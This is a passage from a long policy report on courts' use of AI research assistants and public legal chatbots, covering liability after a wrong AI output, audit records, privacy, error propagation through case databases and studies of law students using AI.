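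The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of the AI's role when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. An explanation that the tool proposed three precedents and the judge relied on two would be much more useful than a notice that "the court used AI", which would leave a litigant with little to object to.

### Monitoring after launch

The AI Act requires suppliers to keep collecting data on how a high-risk system performs in use. Courts must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. India's draft provides for annual audits, but if the model changes soon after an audit, judges could be using an untested version for most of a year. Russia's risk matrix needs an update at least every six months, though updating the matrix does not retest the tool.

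Incident databases, like error reports from judges, omit mistakes that nobody noticed. The published accounts of the Indian draft and the Russian plan do not mention any requirement for experts to grade a random sample of the tools' answers.

Russia also plans to judge the program by its effect on appeals, and aims for at least 15 percent fewer overturned decisions by 2030. Reversals could fall because trial judges make fewer errors, but they could also fall because higher courts catch fewer of them. The plan extends AI to those courts too, and if both levels use the same models and database, a precedent missing from the trial judge's search will probably be missing from the appeal judge's.

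## Who answers for a wrong output

A hypothetical case shows what a person can do after an AI error decides a lawsuit. A tenant pays the rent three weeks late, but before the eviction hearing. The judge asks the court's AI assistant whether the late payment prevents eviction. The country's Supreme Court has held that it does. The assistant finds that judgment and gives the correct case name, number and link, but reports the landlord's losing argument as the holding. The judge cites the judgment and orders the eviction. The tenant loses the home and spends $6,000 on moving and higher rent.

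| Route | Could it reverse the eviction order? | Could it compensate the tenant? | Must the tenant show that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by the same judge | Yes | No | No |
| Appeal | Yes | Rarely, apart from legal costs | No |
| Discipline of the judge | No | No | Usually |
| Sanction of court staff | No | No | Usually |
| Claim against the judge or the state | No | In some countries | No |
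| Claim against the supplier | No | In principle | Yes |

### Correction and appeal

The quickest remedy is to ask the same judge to correct the order. The tenant only has to point to the passage where the Supreme Court decided the question. The main obstacle is finality, the principle that a finished case should stay finished so that the winner can rely on the result. Many courts let judges correct clerical errors in a final judgment but not reconsider the law. U.S. federal courts are more flexible. A party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter a judgment, and at most a year to seek relief from certain mistakes, including the judge's own mistakes of law.

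On appeal, the tenant must show that the judge misread the precedent and that the mistake affected the outcome. Both are easy to show here, but only for someone who reads the whole judgment. The tenant may not have a lawyer to do that, and the deadline to appeal is short. Texas, for example, gives tenants five days to appeal an eviction. If the landlord has already rented the home to someone else, the tenant may win the appeal and still not get the home back.

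Proving that the judge used AI might not help. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum for Spanish lawyers, points out that no procedural rule in Spain settles whether misuse of AI invalidates a ruling. An appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction in 2025 over misuse of a generative AI tool, while Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's use of one in 2024, with conditions. India's Supreme Court treats a decision based on invented judgments as no decision at all. The tenant's precedent is real, though, so misreading it would probably count as an ordinary legal error.

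### Discipline of judges and staff

A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority." The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). The bill targets judges who act recklessly, and they could be referred for possible impeachment (Berg, *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority*, 2026).

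The tenant's complaint would fail under this bill because "fabricated authority" means statutes and cases that don't exist. The bill covers the errors that are easiest to find by looking up a citation but leaves out misread cases, which can do just as much damage.

In April 2026, the Spanish judiciary's disciplinary committee fined a judge €1,000 after he used ChatGPT to help draft an appeal ruling. The fine was for disclosing case information, not for relying on AI. The committee rejected a more serious charge of inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties, for which the investigator had proposed a 15-day suspension. Prosecutors had wanted the case closed without a sanction, according to El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026).

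El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026) reports that the committee voted six to one that the judge had used AI as an aid rather than a substitute. The majority took into account that his panel had already agreed on the outcome and the legal reasons. His colleagues discovered the AI use only because he had left some of his prompts in the draft. A judge who hears tenancy cases alone has no colleagues who must read and sign the ruling.

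Portugal has also opened disciplinary proceedings for gross negligence against judges whose rulings cited nonexistent precedents, according to The Portugal Post (2026). Disciplining a judge for misreading a real case is harder, because judges also misread cases without AI, and a disciplinary body that punished every legal mistake would soon be doing the work of an appeal court.

If a clerk asked the assistant the question, the court could discipline the clerk, but only if it showed that the clerk broke a rule. New York's court employees may use only approved AI tools, and only after training. A clerk who used an unapproved chatbot has clearly broken this rule, but one who passed on an answer from the approved assistant may not have broken any. The tenant normally has no part in disciplining a clerk and may never hear of it.

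### Claims against the judge or the state

In the United States, judicial immunity blocks nearly every lawsuit for damages against a judge. It protects judges even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority. It has two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for cases in which the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Without immunity, losing parties could sue judges personally, and the fear of being sued might influence judges' decisions.

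T. Matthew Phillips, a litigant in a Nevada divorce case, tried to use both exceptions. He alleged that Judge Mari Parlade had relied "wholly" on AI, and argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act. A federal court dismissed the case in August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) lists the four factors the court considered: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets this test. Because the court considered the kind of act, not how the judge had performed it, the tenant's claim would fail too.

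The court never decided whether Parlade had used AI. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips inferred it from a formatting mistake. The judge had rejected five motions for lacking a required phrase, and Phillips said they contained it, though not in capital letters. A hurried person could have made the same mistake. Suing on such a guess is also risky. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada told Phillips to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant, which can restrict a person's right to file more lawsuits.

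Suing the court instead of the judge may not work either. Employers are normally liable for their employees' wrongful acts, but the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, repeated in an unrelated case that this rule does not apply when the employee is immune.

Spain's Organic Law on the Judiciary instead bars claims against judges personally and makes the state liable for judicial error. The tenant would first have to use up the available appeals, then ask the Supreme Court within three months to declare that an error occurred. Spanish courts compensate only glaring errors, so winning an appeal is not enough. Mistaking a party's argument for the holding might qualify, but a debatable reading would not. The state can recover the money from a judge who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

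Under the same law, people can claim compensation for the "abnormal functioning" of the justice system without a prior declaration from the Supreme Court. A tenant could argue that supplying judges with a defective assistant counts as abnormal functioning. The tenant would have to prove a fault in the tool or in how the administration tested it, which is very hard without access to the court's records.

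### Claims against the supplier

To win against the supplier, the tenant would have to prove that the tool produced the false holding, that this was a defect, that the supplier had a legal duty to the tenant, and that the error caused the loss. Each is hard to prove. All language models make some mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove a defect unless there is a standard to compare it with, and courts have published no error rates for their assistants. The tenant has no contract with the supplier that would create a duty. The supplier can also argue that the judge's own decision caused the eviction.

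Suppliers' public statements support that last argument. Thomson Reuters' *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026) places the integrity of the justice system in the hands of practitioners, "and not in the tools they use." Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes Learned Hand, told the Los Angeles Times that judges can verify the tool's output themselves by following the links. A supplier can also point to the links to argue that a judge who did not open them is to blame.

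It is still unclear how American courts will treat such claims. A lawyer who faced possible discipline over a brief with AI errors sued court officials and OpenAI. In July 2026, a federal judge held that the officials were immune and declined to hear the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). The ruling therefore didn't settle whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for invented law. The tenant's claim may be weaker than the lawyer's, because the lawyer had used the product herself and the tenant has not.

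The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But they cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so they would not cover the tenant's moving costs and higher rent.

The court is in a better position to sue because it has a contract, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement for Learned Hand. Under such a cap, it could recover at most $10,000, no matter how many rulings were wrong.

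### The argument that the judge alone should answer

Many official texts place responsibility on the judge. The usual argument is that the judge alone should answer for the result because the judge signs the ruling and can check the tool's answer. Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, gives judges "full and exclusive" responsibility for their rulings, whether or not they use AI, in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). South Korea's courts also tell users that responsibility for the final judgment is theirs.

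A judge's signature gives an order legal force, even if the order contains an error. The Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law." In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, Schlegel adds that the damage from a lawyer's misuse of AI usually ends with the case, while a judge's ruling can affect later ones. That is truer of appeal courts than of a trial judge, whose eviction order sets no binding precedent. But the tenant still needs someone who must defend or correct that order.

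Others may also be at fault, even though the judge signed the ruling. Similarly, a doctor is responsible for a prescription, but the drug's manufacturer is still responsible if the batch was contaminated.

The premise about checking holds only for some errors. The judge in the tenancy case could have caught the mistake by reading further in the Supreme Court's judgment. If the assistant had instead missed a later decision that changed the rule, the judge could have found that decision only by repeating the research.

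Heavy workloads limit how much judges can check, even where checking is possible. Judges in the JudgeGPT trial reported closing about 115 cases a month, and the control group's judgments contained an average of 7.4 references to statutes and precedents. If every case needed such a judgment and each reference took ten minutes to check, the work would take about 142 hours a month. Many cases end without a reasoned judgment, but if only a quarter needed one, checking would still take 35 hours. Klapper, a former law clerk, recalled cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he lacked five free hours to read the motions.

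A judge may also stop checking properly without noticing. In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, Piñeiro Vilas proposes that judicial independence should also include "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form their own view. A judge who is free from outside pressure can still lack this ability, for example after reading a persuasive draft before the case file.

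Spain's rules show most clearly the weakness of holding judges alone responsible. For work on cases, judges may use only the AI systems that the justice administration or the judicial council supplies, and the council audits the administration's systems. Judges therefore can't choose a better tool for this work or test the approved one thoroughly, yet they alone are responsible for rulings that rely on it. They can decline to use it, but that is hard for a judge with a large backlog.

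Where judges are immune from civil liability, making the judge solely responsible also leaves the injured person without compensation. The judge doesn't have to pay, and the supplier and the court administration can both say that the judge is responsible.

### Shared responsibility

The main alternative makes each participant responsible for what they control. The judge answers for relying on the output, the court administration for choosing and testing the tool, and the provider for defects.

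This idea has support in Vietnam, where Ho Chi Minh City's courts planned to start using AI officially in early 2026, after a trial period. Readers asked the newspaper Pháp Luật TP.HCM who would be responsible if a judge relied on AI and got a judgment wrong. Xa Kiều Oanh, a law lecturer, described a layered model in which the judge has final responsibility and can't blame the software, because the judge had a duty to check it. Those who supply, deploy, maintain and update the system also have duties, and are liable if a design fault or lack of control causes harm. Oanh said Vietnamese law had no mechanism for this and called for one that divides civil, administrative and disciplinary liability.

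Oanh attributes the layered model to the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive. The proposal is weak support because the Commission withdrew it and because it mainly concerned evidence and proof of causation in damages claims, not the responsibility of judges.

Nguyễn Văn Dương, another lecturer, focused on the judge, proposing training, a code of ethics, and discipline for judges who issue AI-written judgments without checking them or can't explain their legal basis. Asking judges to explain the legal basis would identify one who had not read the ruling, but not the judge in the tenancy case, who could explain the false holding.

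*Rủi ro và thách thức khi ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a June 2026 article in the prosecutors' journal Kiểm sát, describes legal, ethical, institutional and staffing challenges but acknowledges that careful use of AI could reduce judges' own mistakes. The national court assistant's output is for reference only, according to Dân trí, so the judge is still responsible for checking it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers an argument against putting all the blame on the last person involved. It describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when the whole system fails. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator protects the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

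One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The other readings misled the operators, who shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers' explanation left out the designers of the control room, managers who had put off repairs, and lax regulators.

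Judges fit this description only partly. They usually have days instead of minutes to decide, they know the law, and they can ignore the assistant. They are also immune from paying damages, so the tenant bears most of the harm. The description better fits a clerk who must use the court's tool under time pressure, or judges whose court sets targets for approving AI drafts, as Russia's plan does.

### Objections to dividing responsibility

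Critics of shared responsibility can argue that it makes everyone less careful, since a judge who can blame the supplier has less reason to open the sources. The effect on the number of wrong rulings also depends on how much the supplier improves the tool. Suppose 10 percent of a tool's answers are wrong and judges miss 30 percent of those errors, so 3 percent of answers lead to a wrong ruling. If liability makes the supplier halve the tool's error rate, judges would have to miss more than 60 percent of the remaining errors to produce more wrong rulings than before. If the tool doesn't improve, any loss of care makes the result worse. Nobody has measured how much shared responsibility changes judges' care or tools' error rates.

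Oanh's version reduces this risk because the judge can't use the software's fault as an excuse. The supplier's duty adds to the judge's and doesn't replace any part of it.

The objection about independence is harder to answer, because an administration that has to pay for errors will want to control how judges use the tool. It might monitor their searches or discourage them from departing from the tool's answers. A supplier might accept liability only if judges follow its instructions. Courts could limit this pressure by making the administration and the supplier responsible for the tool's quality, while leaving the merits of each ruling to the appeal courts.

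Shared responsibility also needs someone able to investigate. If the judiciary chose and audited the tool, as in Spain, it would be investigating its own work. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the cost of liability, and a small court might be unable to pay.

### The records needed after an error

No division of responsibility will work unless someone can find out where the error arose. Asking the assistant the same question again is not enough, because the tool may have changed and its answers can vary from one run to the next. In the tenancy case, an investigator would need these records:

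| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The judge's question | Whether it mentioned that the tenant had paid before the hearing |
| Retrieved passages | Whether the model received the court's holding or only the landlord's argument |
| Model version, instructions and date of the database | Whether a recent change caused the error, and which other rulings it may have affected |
| The tool's answer and draft | Whether the false holding came from the tool or someone added it later |
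| Sources opened and edits made | Whether the judge or clerk checked the answer |

If the retrieved passages included the holding and the model still reported the landlord's argument as the holding, the model is mainly at fault. If the retriever supplied only the argument, the problem is in the search or in how the judgment was divided into chunks, which could be the supplier's work or the court's. If the tool's answer was correct and the false holding first appears in a later edit, the tool is not at fault. The judge may share responsibility in all of these cases, but only the records can show whether anyone else does.

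The prompts left in the Spanish judge's draft show what such records can reveal. The AI had mentioned that the court refused a piece of evidence, and the judge asked which evidence it meant and where it got this from. An investigator could tell from this exchange, but not from a polished final ruling, that the judge had questioned at least one of the AI's statements.

Spain's instruction requires systems that judges use in their cases to make operations traceable, but doesn't specify which records to keep or for how long. The records would be useful to the tenant only if they were kept until the deadlines for appeals and compensation claims had passed. The tenant would not need to see them all, because an independent examiner could read them in confidence and report only where the false statement first appeared. This would protect the judge's private reasoning. But the tenant would first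 need a reason to ask for an examination, and judges in Los Angeles, for example, don't have to disclose that they used the tool.

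## Opening the tools to the public and to law students

If the tenant in the eviction case could ask the court's AI assistant about the late payment before the hearing, the tenant might get the same wrong answer as the judge. The tenant would be less likely than the judge to notice the mistake and could give up a good defense because of it. Several courts already offer chatbots that explain procedures and forms to the public, but no court appears to have opened its judges' research tool to everyone.

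### Questions from people without lawyers

By the time a judge uses a research tool, lawyers or court staff have usually put the facts in order. Self-represented litigants have to do this themselves, and they often leave out facts that matter.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law majors, read about real civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Law majors included 86.6 percent of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute. The other students included 68.1 percent, though their messages were almost as long. The sample is tiny. Real litigants remember their own cases better than the students did, but they may still not know which facts matter.

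The researchers also gave incomplete requests to three language models. In only 4 to 7 percent of their answers, the models told the user that key facts were missing, and in 34 to 41 percent they predicted the verdict anyway. In a larger test based on 432 Chinese judgments, the researchers instructed ten models to ask for missing facts. Claude Opus 5 did best, asking at least one useful question in 74 percent of the incomplete consultations. But even after asking questions, the models scored on average 24 percent lower at predicting verdicts than they did with complete consultations. Another language model played the user and had the missing facts, so the models might do worse with real people.

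In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Andrew Lou and David Shin argue that benchmark scores don't predict how well a model will help self-represented litigants. A typical benchmark question presents the facts in order, leaves out irrelevant details and states what stage the case has reached. The score is therefore an upper bound on the model's performance. Litigants depend on the lower bound, which is how well the model handles rambling accounts with missing facts, spelling mistakes and popular myths about the law. Judges' questions are usually much closer to benchmark questions.

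Lou and Shin illustrate the gap by testing three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to the questions or surrounded them with descriptions of beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, so the best model for lawyers may not be the best one for the public. The models are old and the sample is small, and Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions.

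They also suggest that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, because a stronger model helps most when the user supplies good facts. They cite research in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. This argument is less convincing than their point about benchmarks, because developers can also train models to ask for missing facts.

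People without legal training also find it hard to judge the answer. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users deal with AI legal advice. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to evaluate the advice before acting on it. Others acted on it simply because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Comparing models can expose an error that only one makes, but not a myth they all repeat. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch mistakes like these.

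The Free Law Project is developing a Litigant Portal with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota, with an AI assistant that works from material the court provides. Frank (2026) writes in *A Summer of Site Visits* that the portal will carry each court's name and branding so that users know it comes from their court. The court's name adds to the assistant's authority, and some users will take its answers for the court's own view.

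Those answers may not bind the court. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed after the 14th day but within the judge's deadline, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeal was too late. A litigant who misses an equally strict deadline because of a chatbot's answer is unlikely to be treated better.

### Legal information and legal advice

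Courts usually limit public tools to legal information, meaning general explanations of the law and procedure. The tools are not supposed to give legal advice, which applies the law to one person's situation or recommends what that person should do. American court staff follow the same distinction when they answer questions at the counter.

| Tenant's question | Information or advice |
|---|---|
| Which form do I use to respond to an eviction claim? | Information |
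| How long do I have to appeal? | Usually information, unless the answer depends on the facts |
| I paid three weeks late but before the hearing. Can the court still evict me? | Usually advice |
| Should I accept my landlord's settlement offer? | Advice |

One reason for this limit is the law on unauthorized practice. U.S. states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law, which usually includes giving legal advice, though each state defines legal practice differently. England and Wales restrict certain activities, such as conducting litigation, but generally let anyone give legal advice. It is unclear how the American rules apply to a chatbot that a court provides. State supreme courts usually regulate the legal profession, so they could make an exception. Utah's did so in 2020, when it began letting approved businesses without traditional law-firm ownership offer legal services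 on a trial basis.

The other reason is neutrality. A court must not help one side against the other, so its tool should give landlords and tenants the same answer to the same question. A legal aid organization has more freedom. Bay Area Legal Services, a Florida nonprofit, offers a housing chatbot called Bailey B. that helps people request repairs and recover security deposits. It asks follow-up questions, but it too stops short of legal advice, according to Law360's *Fla. Legal Nonprofit Launches AI Tool To Bridge Justice Gap*. Experienced housing lawyers tested it before launch by trying to trick it.

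A tool that avoids giving legal advice can be less accurate as a result. For example, the deadline to appeal a federal civil case depends on whether a federal agency is a party. To give the right deadline, the tool has to ask who the parties are and apply the rule to them, which begins to look like advice. It could instead state both deadlines and explain when each applies. This works when the answer depends on one or two facts, but if it depended on ten, the explanation would be too long for most people to follow.

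A judges' assistant is designed to apply the law to the facts of a case, so opening it to the public unchanged would mean giving legal advice. It would also create problems that a procedural chatbot doesn't have. Litigants could treat its answer as a preview of the ruling and drop a good claim. If the judge uses the same tool, a party could keep rewriting a brief until the tool recommends a ruling in that party's favor. A well-funded party would have more time and skill for this than a tenant without a lawyer.

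### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, is a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. The legal technology company LawDroid, which also worked on Bailey B., developed it with an initial grant from the National Center for State Courts. The team planned to finish in three months but needed more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The court-management podcast *Court Leader's Advantage* (February 17, 2026) reports that Alaska's court system released AVA in January 2026.

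Hallucinations were a problem with every model the team tried. AVA was meant to use only the court's own material, but when the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, a state that has no law school. Early versions also offered condolences, which the developers removed because test users said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss.

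The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form a person needs to transfer a dead relative's car. Each answer needed human review, which took too long, so the team cut the list to 16. The shorter list mixes basic questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had gotten wrong.

This is a sensible way to check that old errors have not returned, but 16 questions can't establish a low error rate. Even if AVA answered all 16 correctly and they were a random sample of users' questions, its true error rate could be as high as 17 percent. With 91 questions, all answered correctly, that figure would be 3.2 percent. Stacey Marz, who heads the court system's administration, told NBC News that the tool needed to be 100 percent accurate because a wrong answer could seriously harm a family or an estate, but a test of either size can't show that level of accuracy.

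The Alaska Court System had hoped that its chatbot, AVA, would match the help its staff give over the phone, but it lowered this goal because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. The court's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users that the chatbot can't give legal advice, predict what will happen in a case or review documents. It also warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks users to check each answer against the linked court pages. A grieving relative can do this more easily than check a judgment, because the court wrote the pages in plain language.

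Running AVA costs very little, about 11 cents for 20 questions in one setup. The main expense is staff time to write the source material, test the answers and repeat the tests when the model changes. The court keeps transcripts and says it may have an outside organization audit AVA's answers and publish a report. Auditing the answers to a random sample of real questions would provide an error rate, which the 16 test questions can't.

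### Chatbots in other courts

India's Supreme Court has launched Su-Sahay, a chatbot on its website for citizens, lawyers and litigants. It helps people find court services and understand procedures, according to Republic World's *AI Comes to India's Supreme Court*, which reports no test results. The court's registry built the chatbot with the National Informatics Centre, which also built LegRAA, a separate research assistant that Indian judges are testing.

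Ho Chi Minh City's courts also have separate tools for the public and for judges. Visitors to the filing office can scan a QR code to ask a chatbot about procedures, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Nghị quyết 57*. Hundreds of users are piloting a separate program that analyzes case files and suggests to judges how to resolve them. In California, Contra Costa Superior Court (2026) introduced Coco, a chatbot that gives general information about services, forms and processes, in February 2026.

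CourtListener's connector may be the closest thing to a public version of a judges' research tool. It lets anyone search real judgments through an AI assistant, but no court vouches for the assistant's answers.

### The case for opening the tools

About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in U.S. state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party, according to Lou and Shin. Without a court's tool, these litigants would often have to use a general chatbot or go without help.

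Even an imperfect tool can be better than these alternatives. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, a human expert scored lower than every AI model at advising a client with a consumer complaint. But the comparison used only one expert and one scenario, and the researchers supplied the facts, so the result is closer to Lou and Shin's upper bound.

When people trust a tool more, more of them act on its answers, whether those are right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask a general chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and half of them act on the answer. Then 50 people act on a wrong answer and 450 on a correct one. If 1,000 people ask a court's tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 90 percent of them act on the answer, 45 act on a wrong answer and 855 on a correct one. The court's tool is much more useful, but if its error rate rose above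 about 5.6 percent, it would mislead more people than the chatbot.

The case for public release is strongest for narrow tools like AVA, which cover one subject and use pages the court has written for the public. It is weaker for a judges' research tool, because users would have to check its answers against case law. A court could instead release only the search function, which would return links to judgments without writing an answer. Search alone would help lawyers, journalists and students more than tenants, but the court would not appear to be giving advice.

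### Privacy when anyone can question the database

In many countries judgments are public, but until recently people had to know where to look for them. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized that this difficulty matters when it distinguished records scattered among courthouses from a computerized summary of one person's criminal history in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). An AI assistant could assemble such a summary in seconds.

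Making public judgments easier to search can expose the private lives of the people named in them. Globe24h, a Romanian website, copied Canadian judgments that were already public and let Google index them, so a search for a person's name could bring up an old divorce or bankruptcy. The site charged people for quick removal. In 2017, Canada's Federal Court ordered the site to take the judgments down. CanLII, the free Canadian database, keeps Google from indexing its judgments.

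Removing names from judgments protects privacy less when a tool searches by meaning. A neighbor could ask about a dentist in a small town who lost custody of two children because of a drinking problem, and the tool might find the judgment without needing a name.

Zhang and colleagues took their 432 cases from a public website, but they still masked sensitive details, replaced names and had experts review every consultation. A court can't do this by hand for its whole collection. Ho Chi Minh City's courts alone have scanned more than 162,000 judgments and decisions. Some date from as early as 1976, and the people involved could not have expected their records to be used this way.

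Before opening a database to the public, a court could exclude family and juvenile cases, block searches for people's names, and show only the passages of legal reasoning. Each measure would make the database less useful. Without the facts, for example, readers can't tell whether a precedent fits their own case, and without name searches, journalists can't investigate how courts treat a particular company.

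The questions people ask are sensitive too. AVA tells users not to enter personal information, but a research tool needs the facts of a user's situation to give a useful answer. A tenant who types "I spent the rent money on a car" into the court's tool has made a written admission to the court. Attorney-client privilege probably wouldn't protect it, because no lawyer was involved. Courts that keep transcripts to improve a tool need a clear rule that judges and opposing parties can't see them.

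### AI-written text in the database

A court's tool can also end up using its own mistakes as sources. Suppose it misstates a holding and a judge copies the mistake into a ruling. Once that ruling is in the database, the tool can retrieve it as support for the same mistake. A careful reader can catch a misgrounded citation by opening the source, but a judge who opens this one will find a real ruling that contains the misstatement.

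How far such errors spread depends on how often later rulings repeat them. If each faulty ruling leads to an average of *R* others, the total number of faulty rulings for each original error, including the original, is

$$
1+R+R^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-R}\qquad(R<1)
$$

If *R* is 0.5, 100 original errors produce 200 faulty rulings in total, and if *R* is 0.9, they produce 1,000. If *R* is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes. Nobody has measured *R* for a court's tool.

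Opening the tool to the public would probably raise *R*, because litigants would repeat the tool's mistakes in their filings. A judge who sees a mistake in a brief and again in the tool's answer could take the repetition for independent confirmation. AI-written rulings might also rank higher in searches, since a model that chooses the search terms may favor the words it uses in drafts.

Court databases almost certainly contain some AI text already. In Pakistan, detection software flagged more of the text in judges' rulings as AI-written after the judges had trained with JudgeGPT, though such software makes mistakes. AI wording is harmless if the ruling states the law correctly, so a court has little reason to exclude every ruling drafted with AI. It would do better to check each new ruling's citations before adding it to the database, and to have the tool trace a legal rule back to the statute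 or higher-court decision it came from. When a court corrects a ruling, it should also search for later rulings that relied on the mistake.

### Law students' work with AI

Law schools face a related problem, because students use these tools while they are still learning to evaluate the answers. This affects courts too, since many of the clerks who check citations for judges are recent graduates. Most experiments so far have measured how well students work with AI, not what they can do without it afterward.

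In the first randomized trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 without a legal database to search. These students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Where GPT-4 helped, the weakest students gained the most.

Newer tools also improved quality in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which tested o1-preview and the retrieval tool Vincent AI. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, according to the University of Michigan's Law Quadrangle (2025). Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50 to 130 percent, and o1-preview deepened the students' analysis. Because every student worked under all three conditions, differences in ability affect the results less. But the trial can't show what the students learned, since none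 took a later test without AI. The Los Angeles default-judgment study, in which law students stood in for court staff, has the same limitation.

Brief training can also help. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on identifying the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26 to 41 percent, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access. If the whole gain came from the extra 15 percent who used the model, they would have gained an average of about 1.8 grade points each. That seems too much, so part of the effect probably comes from chance or from better use by students who would have used the model anyway.

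### Skill without the tool

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested what happens when law students lose access to AI. About 100 second- and third-year students took part. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the tasks and time limits.

| Task | Time limit | Group with early AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
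| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's case, with their own summary at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo on the client's case | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Students who used AI for the summary did 50 to 70 percent better on it and finished faster, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They then also did better on the client's case, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse because they had worked less closely with the sources.

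In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the AI helped students understand the rules, and points out that the advantage disappears after accounting for the quality of their summaries. But the students had those summaries in front of them when they worked on the client's case, so better notes could explain the result without any gain in understanding. The multiple-choice test is better evidence of what students learned, because they took it without notes. It showed no loss of comprehension from using AI, which is reassuring but falls well short of showing a gain.

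In the last task, weaker memos improved with AI and stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their writing less precise. Chance could also explain part of this, because memos that scored high partly through lucky grading would tend to score lower if regraded unchanged. A group that revised without AI would have separated the two effects.

The evidence on how AI affects students' skills is mixed. In a Cornell study cited by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School, students who used AI on one task did worse and gave up sooner on later ones (Bloomberg Government, *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026). The design of the tool may matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from Tsinghua University, describes a system in which students work through legal scenarios with several AI characters. Students learned more legal reasoning from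 it than from an ordinary chatbot running on the same model, but the system's developers ran the study. None of these experiments followed students for years, and Schwarcz still considers the long-term loss of skill a serious risk.

### Law schools' policies

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, has collected AI policies from 128 of the 196 American law schools. Of the 58 schools with rules on graded work, most ban AI unless the instructor allows it, according to LawSites' *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026). Nearly all of the 53 with rules on exams do the same. Some teaching about AI is required at 26 schools. These counts are approximate because Perlman built the archive with ChatGPT and did not check every entry.

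| School | Graded papers | Exams | Teaching with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | No AI, except to identify sources | No AI | Courses on AI, and exemptions for instructors |
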